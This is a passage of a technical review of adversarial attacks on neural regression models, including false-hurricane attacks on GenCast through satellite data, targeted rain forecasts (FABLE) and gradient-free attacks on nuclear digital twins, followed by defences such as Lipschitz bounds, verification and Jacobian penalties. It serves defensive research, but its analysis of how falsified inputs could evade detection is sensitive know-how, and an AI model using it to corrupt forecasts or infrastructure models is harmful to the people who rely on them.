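The perturbation may alter every variable at every grid point, so the paper's abstract is misleading when it says that the attack changes less than 0.1 per cent of the measurements. The figure appears to refer to the amount of added noise. On average, the attack needed a noise increase of about 0.08 per cent to produce extreme wind or temperature and less than 0.05 per cent for extreme rain. The limit was 0.25 per cent, which Imgrund and colleagues consider a cautious estimate of what one of roughly 100 weather satellites could contribute.

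The paper measures the increase against the background error, the typical difference between a short forecast and the final estimate of the same state. The variances of independent errors add, so if the total standard deviation rises by 0.08 per cent, the perturbation's standard deviation is √(1.0008² − 1), or 4 per cent of the background error's. At the limit of 0.25 per cent, it is 7 per cent. The paper's wording could also mean that the perturbation itself is only 0.08 or 0.25 per cent as large as the background error. The detection results fit the larger values better, because even the best statistical test could not detect a perturbation of 0.25 per cent, yet the paper's test detected 46 per cent of DP-Attacker's temperature attacks.

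Either way, the perturbation is much smaller than the errors that GenCast's inputs normally contain. Those errors evidently don't produce false hurricanes, so the attack must change the inputs in directions that ordinary errors rarely do.

#### Could a test detect it?

The detection test checks whether the variance of the errors is higher than expected. It assumes an ideal defender who knows the normal variance exactly. Even so, it caught only 3.1 per cent of the wind attacks, 3.0 per cent of the temperature attacks and 0.2 per cent of the rain attacks.

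These rates depend on how many false alarms the defender accepts. A test for raised variance flags attacked data at least as often as clean data, so a detection rate of 0.2 per cent implies a false-alarm rate no higher than that. Each state contains over five million values, and a noise increase of 0.08 per cent raises their variance by 0.16 per cent, about 2.5 times the sampling error if the values are independent. A less strict test, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, would detect this increase about four times in five, but with two forecasts a day it would also raise about three false alarms a month.

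Real forecasters could not do this well, because atmospheric errors are correlated and their variance changes with the weather. Imgrund and colleagues are probably right that this test would fail in practice, but the 3.1 per cent rate is not an upper limit on what an ideal defender could detect.

#### From a satellite to the grid

Getting the weights is the easiest part of this attack, because Google and other developers have published the weights of leading weather models. Controlling the input is much harder. Google's GenCast receives a grid of temperatures, winds and other variables. That grid is estimated through data assimilation, which combines a short forecast from earlier data with observations from satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations. An attacker who controls one satellite can change only that satellite's readings, which are one of many sources for the grid.

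Suppose a small change o in the readings changes the estimated state by Ko, where the matrix K describes how the assimilation uses the readings. The forecast then changes by about JKo, where J is the network's Jacobian, so the attacker must work with JK instead of J. Assimilation spreads each reading smoothly over neighbouring points and related variables, so there may be many patterns on the grid that the attacker can't produce. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that they attacked the grid directly and argue that their noise limit keeps the attack realistic. The limit restricts the perturbation's size, but it doesn't ensure that one satellite could produce the required pattern. An attack through an actual assimilation system would be much stronger evidence.

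The attacker must also know, before the satellite's data are due, roughly what state the other instruments will produce. Forecasters issue new predictions all the time, so the attacker would have to keep manipulating the data until someone acts on the false forecast. Imgrund and colleagues point out that this could also help the attacker, because assimilation carries information from one state to the next and smaller changes could build up, but they did not test it.

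Forecasters can partly check an extreme forecast by running a physical model from the same altered state. If the physical model predicts no storm, they have reason to be suspicious, although the neural model could be the more accurate one. This check can't catch an attack that hides a storm unless forecasters run the physical model every time.

### A false forecast for one place

An attack that raises the forecast wind as far as possible can also disturb the forecast elsewhere. *FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) looks for a perturbation that produces chosen values at selected places and leaves the rest of the forecast unchanged. One example is a false forecast of heavy rain in a farming region, which someone could use to profit on the commodity markets.

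FABLE attacks two networks, CLCRN and FourCastNet, which predict a single variable, such as temperature or rainfall, for the next 12 time steps from the previous 12. One backward pass therefore gives the exact gradient of the forecast, which makes the attack much easier to compute than the one on GenCast. The CLCRN data cover 1,320 places in North America, and the FourCastNet data cover 2,048 points around the globe. The original FourCastNet predicts many variables together, so results for this single-variable version may not carry over to it.

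Deng and colleagues first tried three existing gradient attacks on CLCRN. A larger budget brought the forecast closer to the target at the selected places, but it also caused larger errors elsewhere and made the altered input easier to notice. Random noise did much worse overall, even though the attacker kept the best of many samples. In one example near New York, however, noise came about as close to the target values as the gradient attacks did. When there are only a few values to match, a random sample may fit them by luck, but it also changes the forecast everywhere else.

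FABLE's objective has two parts. One measures the distance between the forecast and the target, and the other penalises changes to the input, with a smaller penalty for fine detail than for broad patterns. To separate fine detail from broad patterns, FABLE applies a wavelet transform along time, longitude and latitude. The transform replaces each pair of neighbouring values with their sum, which describes the broad pattern, and their difference, which describes the fine detail, both divided by √2. For example, 10 and 14 become 17.0 and −2.8. As in an ℓ∞ attack, no input value may change by more than ε.

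In a test with ten American cities as targets, allowing more change in the fine detail kept the altered input closer to the original and better preserved its correlations in space and time, but the forecast matched the target less well. Deng and colleagues report that FABLE still hits its targets about as well as earlier attacks while changing the input less.

They also prove that changing only the fine detail alters the input less than changing only the broad pattern, if the changes to the wavelet values are smaller. This adds little, because the transform preserves ℓ2 length, so a smaller change to the wavelet values always produces a smaller change to the input. The experiment is a stronger argument for FABLE than this proof.

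Fine patterns may be a poor choice for an attacker who can't write directly to the grid. Data assimilation smooths out differences between neighbouring points that are unsupported by the rest of the data, so it could remove the changes that FABLE tends to make. Deng and colleagues measure how natural the altered grid looks, but not whether false observations could produce it. Because they use only one variable, they also can't check whether a change in temperature is consistent with the pressure and wind, as a weather service could.

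The GenCast attack has a local target but a perturbation that covers the globe, although their paper describes the attack as limited to certain regions of the input. In both attacks, the attacker must therefore influence the input over a wide area, or restrict the perturbation further and accept a weaker effect.

### An attack without gradients

All the attacks described so far need the weights of the target network or of a similar one. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, the study of networks that replace simulations of heat and coolant flow in nuclear systems, instead uses an attack that doesn't need gradients. The attack changes only a few inputs and searches for them by running the network on trial inputs and comparing the results.

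An attacker can therefore sometimes find a damaging perturbation without white-box access. A search of this kind is practical when the attacker changes very few inputs and can run the network often. For a network with 1,000 inputs, trying the highest and lowest allowed value of each takes 2,000 runs. Trying all four combinations for every pair takes about two million, so a guided search becomes important when the attacker changes more than one input. Networks that replace slow simulations are designed to run fast, which makes these searches quicker.

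The Jacobian can still show whether the search came close to the worst case. An engineer can compare the input with the longest Jacobian column to the one the search selected. If the gradient-free attack finds a larger shift than the Jacobian predicts, the network is probably curved.

Keeping the weights secret would protect such a network only if attackers also could not run a copy of it. For a weather service, withholding the weights would be a real obstacle to attackers. Imgrund and colleagues calculate that 1,000 trials on a system that issues one forecast every 12 hours would take about 500 days. In the nuclear case, falsifying the inputs is probably the harder step for an outsider. The operators could compare a suspicious sensor reading with neighbouring sensors, which may catch an attacker who changes only one or two readings more easily than one who changes all of them slightly.

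## How can the worst-case shift be bounded or reduced?

A successful attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case shift, and a better search can only raise that bound. An engineer who wants to promise that an arrival estimate will never move by more than 15 minutes needs an upper bound that holds for every perturbation within the budget, including untested ones.

Upper bounds usually come from a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the size of the input change. Nguyen and Raff point out that a perturbation of size ε can therefore shift the prediction by at most Lε. The true worst case lies between the largest shift any attack has produced and Lε. The linear estimate ε‖J‖p→q is neither a lower nor an upper bound, because curvature can make the true worst case larger or smaller than the estimate.

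### Multiplying the layer norms

Each layer of a fully connected ReLU network multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds constants and, except in the last layer, replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose two inputs are a distance s apart. After the first weight matrix, W₁, they are at most ‖W₁‖s apart, where ‖W₁‖ is the matrix's largest singular value. Adding the same constants to both leaves the distance unchanged, and replacing negative numbers with zero never increases it. Repeating the argument for all m layers gives

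L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ ⋯ ‖Wₘ‖.

Computing the bound takes a few rounds of power iteration per layer and needs no data, so the bound holds for every input. But Roth and colleagues warn that such global bounds can be arbitrarily loose.

The earlier arrival estimate with a flat spot shows why:

f(x) = 120 + 100·max(0, x − 0.1) − 100·max(0, x − 0.2).

The first layer copies the input to two hidden units, so its matrix is the column (1, 1), with norm √2. The second layer has the weights (100, −100), with norm 100√2. The product of the two norms is 200, so for a budget of 0.3 the bound on the shift is 60 minutes. The true worst-case shift from x = 0 is 10 minutes.

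The bound is too large by a factor of two because the first layer moves both hidden units together, while the output changes most when they move in opposite directions. The slope therefore never exceeds 100. The bound is too large by another factor of three because the slope is 100 only over a distance of 0.1, but the calculation uses the maximum slope over the full 0.3. Mismatches between layers compound with depth, so a factor of two at each of ten joins between layers would make the bound about 1,000 times too large.

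A global constant also depends on the steepest point in the input space, even if no real flight comes near it. Nguyen and Raff add that it barely constrains the model in flatter regions, where a good model should change much more slowly than L allows.

### Tighter bounds and exact verification

Considering only inputs within the budget gives a tighter bound. The simplest method computes an interval for every hidden unit. For x between −0.3 and 0.3, one hidden unit in the example lies between 0 and 0.2, and the other between 0 and 0.1. The estimate therefore lies between 110 and 140 minutes, and the shift is at most 20. This takes about as much computation as two forward passes. The bound is still too high because the method treats the hidden units as independent. An estimate of 140 would require x = 0.3 for one unit and x ≤ 0.2 for the other, but both units receive the same x.

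The same intervals show which hidden units can switch on or off within the budget. Units that cannot switch contribute a fixed factor to the Jacobian, and each of the others contributes a factor between 0 and 1. The largest operator norm of the Jacobian over these factors is a local Lipschitz constant. In the example, both units can switch, so the local constant is 100 and the bound is 30 minutes. At a budget of 0.05, neither unit can switch and the constant is zero, so the estimate cannot move. Finding the largest norm exactly may require computing a Jacobian for every on/off combination of the units that can switch, so practical methods often compute an upper bound instead.

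Exact verification divides the problem into cases, one for each on/off combination of the undecided units. Within a case the network is linear, so finding the largest output under an ℓ1 or ℓ∞ budget is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The largest shift over all the cases is the true worst case. In the example, three cases occur, with estimates of exactly 120, between 120 and 130, and exactly 130.

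| Method | Shift in minutes | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| One-step Jacobian attack | 0 | lower bound |
| PGD from a start above 0.1 | 10 | lower bound |
| Exact verification | 10 | true worst case |
| Intervals | 20 | upper bound |
| Local Lipschitz constant times budget | 30 | upper bound |
| Product of layer norms times budget | 60 | upper bound |

Thirty undecided units allow about a billion cases. Verification software skips many of them by computing a quick upper bound on the shift for a group of cases and discarding the group if that bound doesn't exceed the largest shift found so far. A strong attack therefore speeds up verification by providing a large shift to compare against.

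No known method avoids exponential growth for every network, and the earlier results on operator norms explain why. For any matrix J, we can build a network with two hidden units for each row, one computing max(0, row·z) and the other max(0, −row·z). If the output is the sum of all the hidden units, it equals ‖Jz‖1. The worst shift from z = 0 under an ℓ∞ budget of ε is then ε‖J‖∞→1, which is NP-hard to compute. Exact verification is therefore NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

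The exact worst-case shift can still be easy to compute for small tabular networks. The power-plant network of Gupta and colleagues has 16 hidden units, so there are at most 65,536 on/off combinations to check, and many of those cannot occur with only four inputs. An exact calculation could replace the measured shift of 0.0040 with the true worst case. Their abalone network has 1,024 hidden units, and how hard the calculation is would depend on how many of them can switch on or off within the perturbation budget.

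### Spectral normalisation

Engineers can also limit the Lipschitz constant during training. To keep it at or below L in a network with m layers, they limit each layer's largest singular value to the m-th root of L, because the product of the m limits is then L. For three layers and L = 8, the limit per layer is 2. Spectral normalisation enforces this limit by dividing each weight matrix by an estimate of its largest singular value and multiplying the result by the limit.

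Gupta and colleagues retrained their four networks in this way, keeping the same architectures. The table compares the ℓ2 Jacobian attack on the standard and constrained networks at the lower of the two budgets they tested.

| Data set | ε | Fooling error, standard | Fooling error, constrained | SMAPE, standard | SMAPE, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0039 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
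| Red wine | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.017 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Abalone | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Flights | 0.1 | 0.0118 | 0.0091 | 0.91 | 0.49 |

The shift fell by 86 per cent on wine and 69 per cent on abalone, but by only 23 per cent on flights and hardly at all on the power plant. These shifts were measured with attacks, so they are lower bounds on the worst case. The guaranteed upper bound is Lε, but Gupta and colleagues do not give their values of L.

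No clean error is reported for the constrained networks, so how much accuracy they lose is unknown. This is a serious omission, because a network that gave every wine the same score would have a fooling error of zero.

For the flight network, the percentage errors suggest that the constrained network's clean error is roughly double the standard network's. If an attack adds a shift s to a clean error b, the example's SMAPE score is 2s/(2b + s). Inserting the reported averages and solving for b gives a clean error of about 0.007 for the standard network, whose actual clean error is 0.0092, and about 0.014 for the constrained one. The figures for a budget of 0.2 also suggest a rough doubling. If so, the constrained network's total error under attack would be no lower than the standard network's. The calculation treats every flight as average, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but some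 increase seems likely. If clean errors had not changed, a 23 per cent smaller shift should have lowered the score by less than 23 per cent, but it fell by 46 per cent.

Roth and colleagues penalized each layer's largest singular value in CIFAR-10 classifiers instead of imposing a hard limit. They chose the penalty's strength so that the network was as accurate on clean images as an adversarially trained one. At that strength, the penalty barely changed the Jacobian's singular values and did not make the network substantially more robust. Classification differs from regression, but this result is another reason to ask how much accuracy the constrained regression networks lost.

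### Penalising the Jacobian

A more direct approach is to add to the training loss a penalty on the Jacobian at each training example. The penalty is usually the squared Frobenius norm, ‖J‖F², which is the sum of the squared entries. It also equals the sum of the squared singular values, because both equal the trace of JᵀJ, so the Frobenius norm is never smaller than the largest singular value. For the earlier matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), the squared entries add up to 50, and so do the squared singular values, 45 and 5. The Frobenius norm is 7.07 and the largest singular value is 6.71.

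When the network has one output, the Jacobian's largest singular value equals its Frobenius norm, so the penalty acts on exactly the worst-case shift that the linear approximation gives under an ℓ2 budget. The two norms can differ greatly when there are many outputs. For example, an autoencoder with a million inputs that copied each one perfectly to its output would have a largest singular value of 1 and a Frobenius norm of 1,000.

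Computing the penalty exactly takes one backward pass per output, but a random estimate takes only one in total. If u is a vector of random signs, the average of ‖Jᵀu‖2² is ‖J‖F². In the example, u = (1, 1) gives 74 and u = (1, −1) gives 26, which average 50. Training also needs another backward pass to differentiate the penalty with respect to the weights.

Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, add the penalty to classifiers in an extra phase after normal training, so the method can also improve an existing network. They justify the penalty with the mean value theorem. When the input moves from x to x + e, the ratio of the output change to the input change is at most ‖J(x′)‖F for some point x′ on the line between them. But the penalty lowers this norm at the training examples, and x′ may not be one of them.

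In Jakubovitz and Giryes's tests on a digit classifier, penalising the Jacobian lowered its average Frobenius norm from 0.14 to 0.0315 on clean images, and from 0.188 to 0.055 on images perturbed by DeepFool. The penalised network's norm was still 75 per cent higher on perturbed images than on clean ones. A small Jacobian at the clean input is good evidence of robustness nearby, but it does not guarantee it. Jakubovitz and Giryes also report that the penalty protected better than adversarial training against FGSM and DeepFool, with little change in clean accuracy.

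Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, connect the penalty to the loss under attack. Suppose the loss ℓ never changes by more than c times the change in the output. Then the linearised loss under an ℓ2 attack is at most

ℓ + cε‖J‖F ≤ ℓ + ε/2 + (ε/2)c²‖J‖F².

The second step uses the fact that a ≤ (1 + a²)/2 for any number a. For an ℓ∞ attack, the sum of the absolute entries of J replaces the Frobenius norm. In regression, the theorem applies to the absolute error with c = 1, but it applies to the squared error only if the errors are bounded, because the slope of the squared error grows with the error. The bound also ignores curvature. Wu and Li multiply the penalty by an adjustable factor, so the loss they minimise in practice may not be an upper bound even in the linear approximation.

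In a five-layer digit classifier trained on only 1,000 images, the penalty raised test accuracy under an ℓ2 PGD attack with a budget of 0.5 from 69.2 to 87.6 per cent. It also raised clean accuracy from 89.5 to 93.6 per cent, probably because a network with so little training data overfits without a penalty.

Wu and Li also prove bounds on how much worse the penalised loss can be on new data than on training data. The bounds explain why a smaller Jacobian helps, but they are too weak to certify that classifier. For its roughly 110,000 weights and 1,000 images, one term in the bound for ℓ∞ attacks exceeds 10,000, while a network that guesses among ten digits has a loss of 2.3.

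### A penalty that allows some change

Since the right answer in regression also changes with the input, the penalty that Nguyen and Raff propose tolerates as much change as the training data suggest is normal. For each training example, they:

1. find its nearest neighbour in the training data, and the difference between the two true values;
2. draw 100 random perturbations, within a radius proportional to the distance to that neighbour;
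3. penalise the squared shift in the prediction, but only for perturbations whose shift exceeds the difference in true values.

This method, called adversarial numerical stability regularisation (ANSR), needs no second derivatives but is similar to a Jacobian penalty. In the linear approximation, random changes of up to r in each input produce an average squared shift of r²‖g‖₂²/3. Without the tolerance, ANSR would therefore penalise the squared length of the gradient.

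The defence was tested on six tasks with networks of one hidden layer and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. The table gives mean squared errors on clean inputs and under a ten-step PGD attack. "Gradient" is an alternative defence that penalises the gradient of the training loss.

| Task | Clean, no defence | Clean, ANSR | Clean, gradient | PGD, no defence | PGD, ANSR | PGD, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
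| Boston house prices | 14.7 | 14.8 | 13.2 | 48.9 | 25.0 | 37.3 |
| Murders per community | 1,840 | 252 | 1,760 | 2,010 | 287 | 1,910 |
| Position of CT slices | 94 | 145 | 102 | 522 | 321 | 376 |
| Malware risk score | 0.067 | 0.062 | 0.072 | 0.322 | 0.251 | 0.157 |
| Ship compressor decay | 0.00034 | 0.00031 | 0.00036 | 0.0173 | 0.0118 | 0.0142 |
| Ship turbine decay | 0.00014 | 0.00016 | 0.00015 | 0.0132 | 0.0127 | 0.0133 |

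ANSR has the lowest error under attack on five of the six tasks, but the size of the benefit varies. On house prices it halves the error under attack without reducing clean accuracy. On CT slices it lowers the error under attack by 39 per cent but raises the clean error by 54 per cent. On murders it lowers the error under attack by a factor of seven, mostly by improving clean accuracy, although the error that the attack adds also falls, from 170 to 35. On turbine decay the gain is much smaller than the variation between retrained networks.

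The gradient defence performs best on malware, but that result looks suspicious because ten-step PGD caused a smaller error against it (0.157) than one-step FGSM did (0.169). FGSM's perturbation fits within PGD's budget, so PGD must have missed a stronger one. This network's output passes through a sigmoid, which flattens near 0 and 1, so gradient masking may explain part of the apparent robustness.

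The rival defence is also weaker than a penalty on the Jacobian g itself. It penalises the loss gradient, 2(f(x) − y)g, which approaches zero as the network fits a training example, however large g is. Wu and Li make the same point about loss-gradient penalties. The experiment therefore shows that ANSR usually beats this penalty, but not whether it would beat a penalty on g.

*Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) proposes another training method, which limits how much information about the input the network keeps in its internal representation. The method achieved lower errors under FGSM and PGD than other information bottleneck methods, but like ANSR it provides no upper bound on the shift.

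### Adversarial training as a norm penalty

Adversarial training attacks each training example at every step and updates the weights to reduce the resulting loss. Roth and colleagues show that under certain conditions this is the same as penalising an operator norm of the Jacobian. Their version of the training loss is

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · max ‖f(x + e) − f(x)‖q, with ‖e‖p ≤ ε.

If the network is linear over all perturbations within the budget, the maximum shift is ε‖J(x)‖p→q, so the second term penalises this operator norm. Roth and colleagues call the penalty data-dependent because it uses the Jacobian at the training examples, while spectral normalisation limits the weight matrices regardless of the data.

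Training replaces the exact maximum with a gradient attack. The theorem depends on the earlier result that this attack becomes power iteration if the network is piecewise linear, the budget stays within one linear region and the step size grows without limit. Roth and colleagues prove it when p and q are each 1, 2 or ∞. In the NP-hard cases, power iteration can miss the maximum, so training may penalise a value smaller than the true norm.

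In practice, the perturbation budget usually spans several linear regions. Roth and colleagues argue that the equivalence still holds approximately as long as the Jacobian changes little, and their tests on CIFAR-10 classifiers support this. Adversarial training and a direct penalty on the largest singular value of J(x) made the networks equally robust. Both methods lowered the leading singular values, and both enlarged the linear regions around the data but not elsewhere. The theorem does not depend on labels, so it also applies to regression, but Roth and colleagues did not test a regression network.

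A penalty on the Jacobian's Frobenius norm is expected to work less well than one on its largest singular value, because it also suppresses directions that matter less to an attacker. If the network has only one output, its Jacobian has only one singular value, so this disadvantage does not apply.

Ordinary adversarial training for regression measures the error from y and usually squares it. For a one-output network that is linear within the budget, the worst squared error is

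(|r| + ε‖g‖p*)² = r² + 2ε|r|‖g‖p* + ε²‖g‖p*²,

where r is the clean error. The middle term penalises steep slopes most where the network already fits badly. With a clean error of 4 minutes and a largest shift of 5, the squared error rises from 16 to 81, and the middle term accounts for 40 of the increase.

Neither adversarial training nor its norm penalty guarantees anything about a new input. Adversarial training also adds several forward and backward passes to each training step, one pair for each step of the attack.

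### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives an upper bound for networks that are too large to verify. It replaces the network f with the average

h(x) = average of f(x + σz),

where z is a vector of independent standard Gaussian noise and σ sets the noise level. If every output of f lies between a and b, the smoothed function h has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most

(b − a) / (σ√(2π)).

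The slope of h in a unit direction u is the average of (f(x + σz) − c)(u·z)/σ for any constant c. If c is the midpoint of a and b, then |f(x + σz) − c| is at most (b − a)/2, and the average of |u·z| is √(2/π). Multiplying these two values and dividing by σ gives the bound.

The argument depends only on the network's output range. For a steering angle between −1 and 1 and σ = 0.5, the constant is about 1.6, so an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.1 can move the smoothed angle by at most 0.16. No perturbation shorter than about 0.19 can move it by 0.3, the threshold that Deng and colleagues used for driving models. Zhang and Frank look for a radius of this kind in their work on certified regression.

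The guarantee covers the noise-averaged prediction h, not the original network f, and h can only be estimated. With 10,000 noisy runs, the estimate is within 0.04 of h with 99.9 per cent confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality. Allowing for this error in both the clean and the attacked prediction raises the bound on the shift from 0.16 to about 0.24. More noise lowers the Lipschitz constant of h but also makes h less sensitive to real differences between inputs.

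A wide output range also weakens the bound. If arrival estimates can range from 0 to 1,000 minutes, the same noise and budget allow a shift of 80 minutes. Clipping the estimates to a narrower range around the airline's schedule would tighten the bound, provided the attacker can't alter the schedule.

### What is the best that any method can achieve?

The methods so far concern particular networks. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, ask how small the error under attack can be for any method that learns from n examples. They measure the expected worst distance between the estimate at the perturbed input and the true function at the clean input. For the squared distance, the best achievable error shrinks at the rate

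r^(2·min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β + d)).

Here r is the largest ℓ2 size of a perturbation, d is the number of inputs, and β is the smoothness of the true function, roughly the number of derivatives it has. The second term is the usual error from limited data, and r adds the effect of the attack.

Constants aside, the attack matters only when its term is the larger one. With four inputs and β = 2, the two terms are equal at r = 0.1 for 10,000 examples and at r = 0.01 for 100 million. More data thus makes the estimate more accurate, but smaller attacks can then dominate the remaining error. No amount of data removes the attack term, because even a perfect estimate of the true function would be evaluated at the perturbed input, where the function's value differs from its value at the clean input.

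The result assumes that the inputs fill a unit cube without very dense or empty areas, that the noise has no heavier tails than a Gaussian, and that perturbed inputs stay in the cube. The lower limit on the error also requires that the attacker can move inputs along at least one fixed direction, which every ℓp budget allows. The rate applies to an average over inputs and has unknown constants, so it can't be used to certify a single arrival estimate.

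Peng and Yang reach the optimal rate with an estimator that divides the cube into cells and fits a polynomial to the examples near each cell's centre. The fitting neighbourhood must be at least about as wide as the perturbation. They also construct a version that does not require r or β as inputs, and its rate is worse by at most a logarithmic factor. Neither estimator is a neural network, and they leave open whether adversarial training can reach the same rate.

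They also give an example showing that ordinary accuracy does not guarantee accuracy under attack. Suppose an estimator is wrong only at isolated points spaced extremely close together. A random input almost never hits one, so the ordinary squared error can be optimal. But an attacker can move any input to one of these points with a tiny perturbation, so the error under attack does not shrink.

### Evasion as a game

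A worst-case bound assumes an attacker who wants the largest possible shift. Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho (2025), in *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis*, instead model an attacker with a particular goal, such as a homeowner who understates the distance to the nearest station to get a higher valuation. The learner first chooses the weights w of a linear predictor, w·x. The attacker then alters some of the data to bring the predictions close to chosen target values. The learner tries to choose weights that predict the true values well on both the unaltered and the altered data.

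The adversary often has several equally good options. Benfield and colleagues assume it chooses the one that harms the learner most, which makes the model pessimistic. They also require the altered data to stay similar to the original, because a surveyor would notice if the data falsely placed a house next to the station.

A similarity limit based on the cosine of the angle between the original and altered feature vectors doesn't prevent scaling. Raising every feature by 10 per cent leaves the cosine at 1 but also raises the prediction w·x by 10 per cent. An adversary can therefore reach any target with the same sign as the original prediction without approaching the limit. Adding an ℓp budget would restrict the scaling.

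Benfield and colleagues report that their predictor outperforms existing methods on two data sets. The altered data also stay in their original units, so an engineer can see which features an adversary would have to change most.

The model does not guarantee a maximum shift. The algorithm looks for points that satisfy necessary conditions for an optimum, but these may not be the best weights, even against the assumed adversary. Because the predictor is linear, though, an engineer can calculate its exact worst-case shift afterwards, which is ε‖w‖p* under an ℓp budget.
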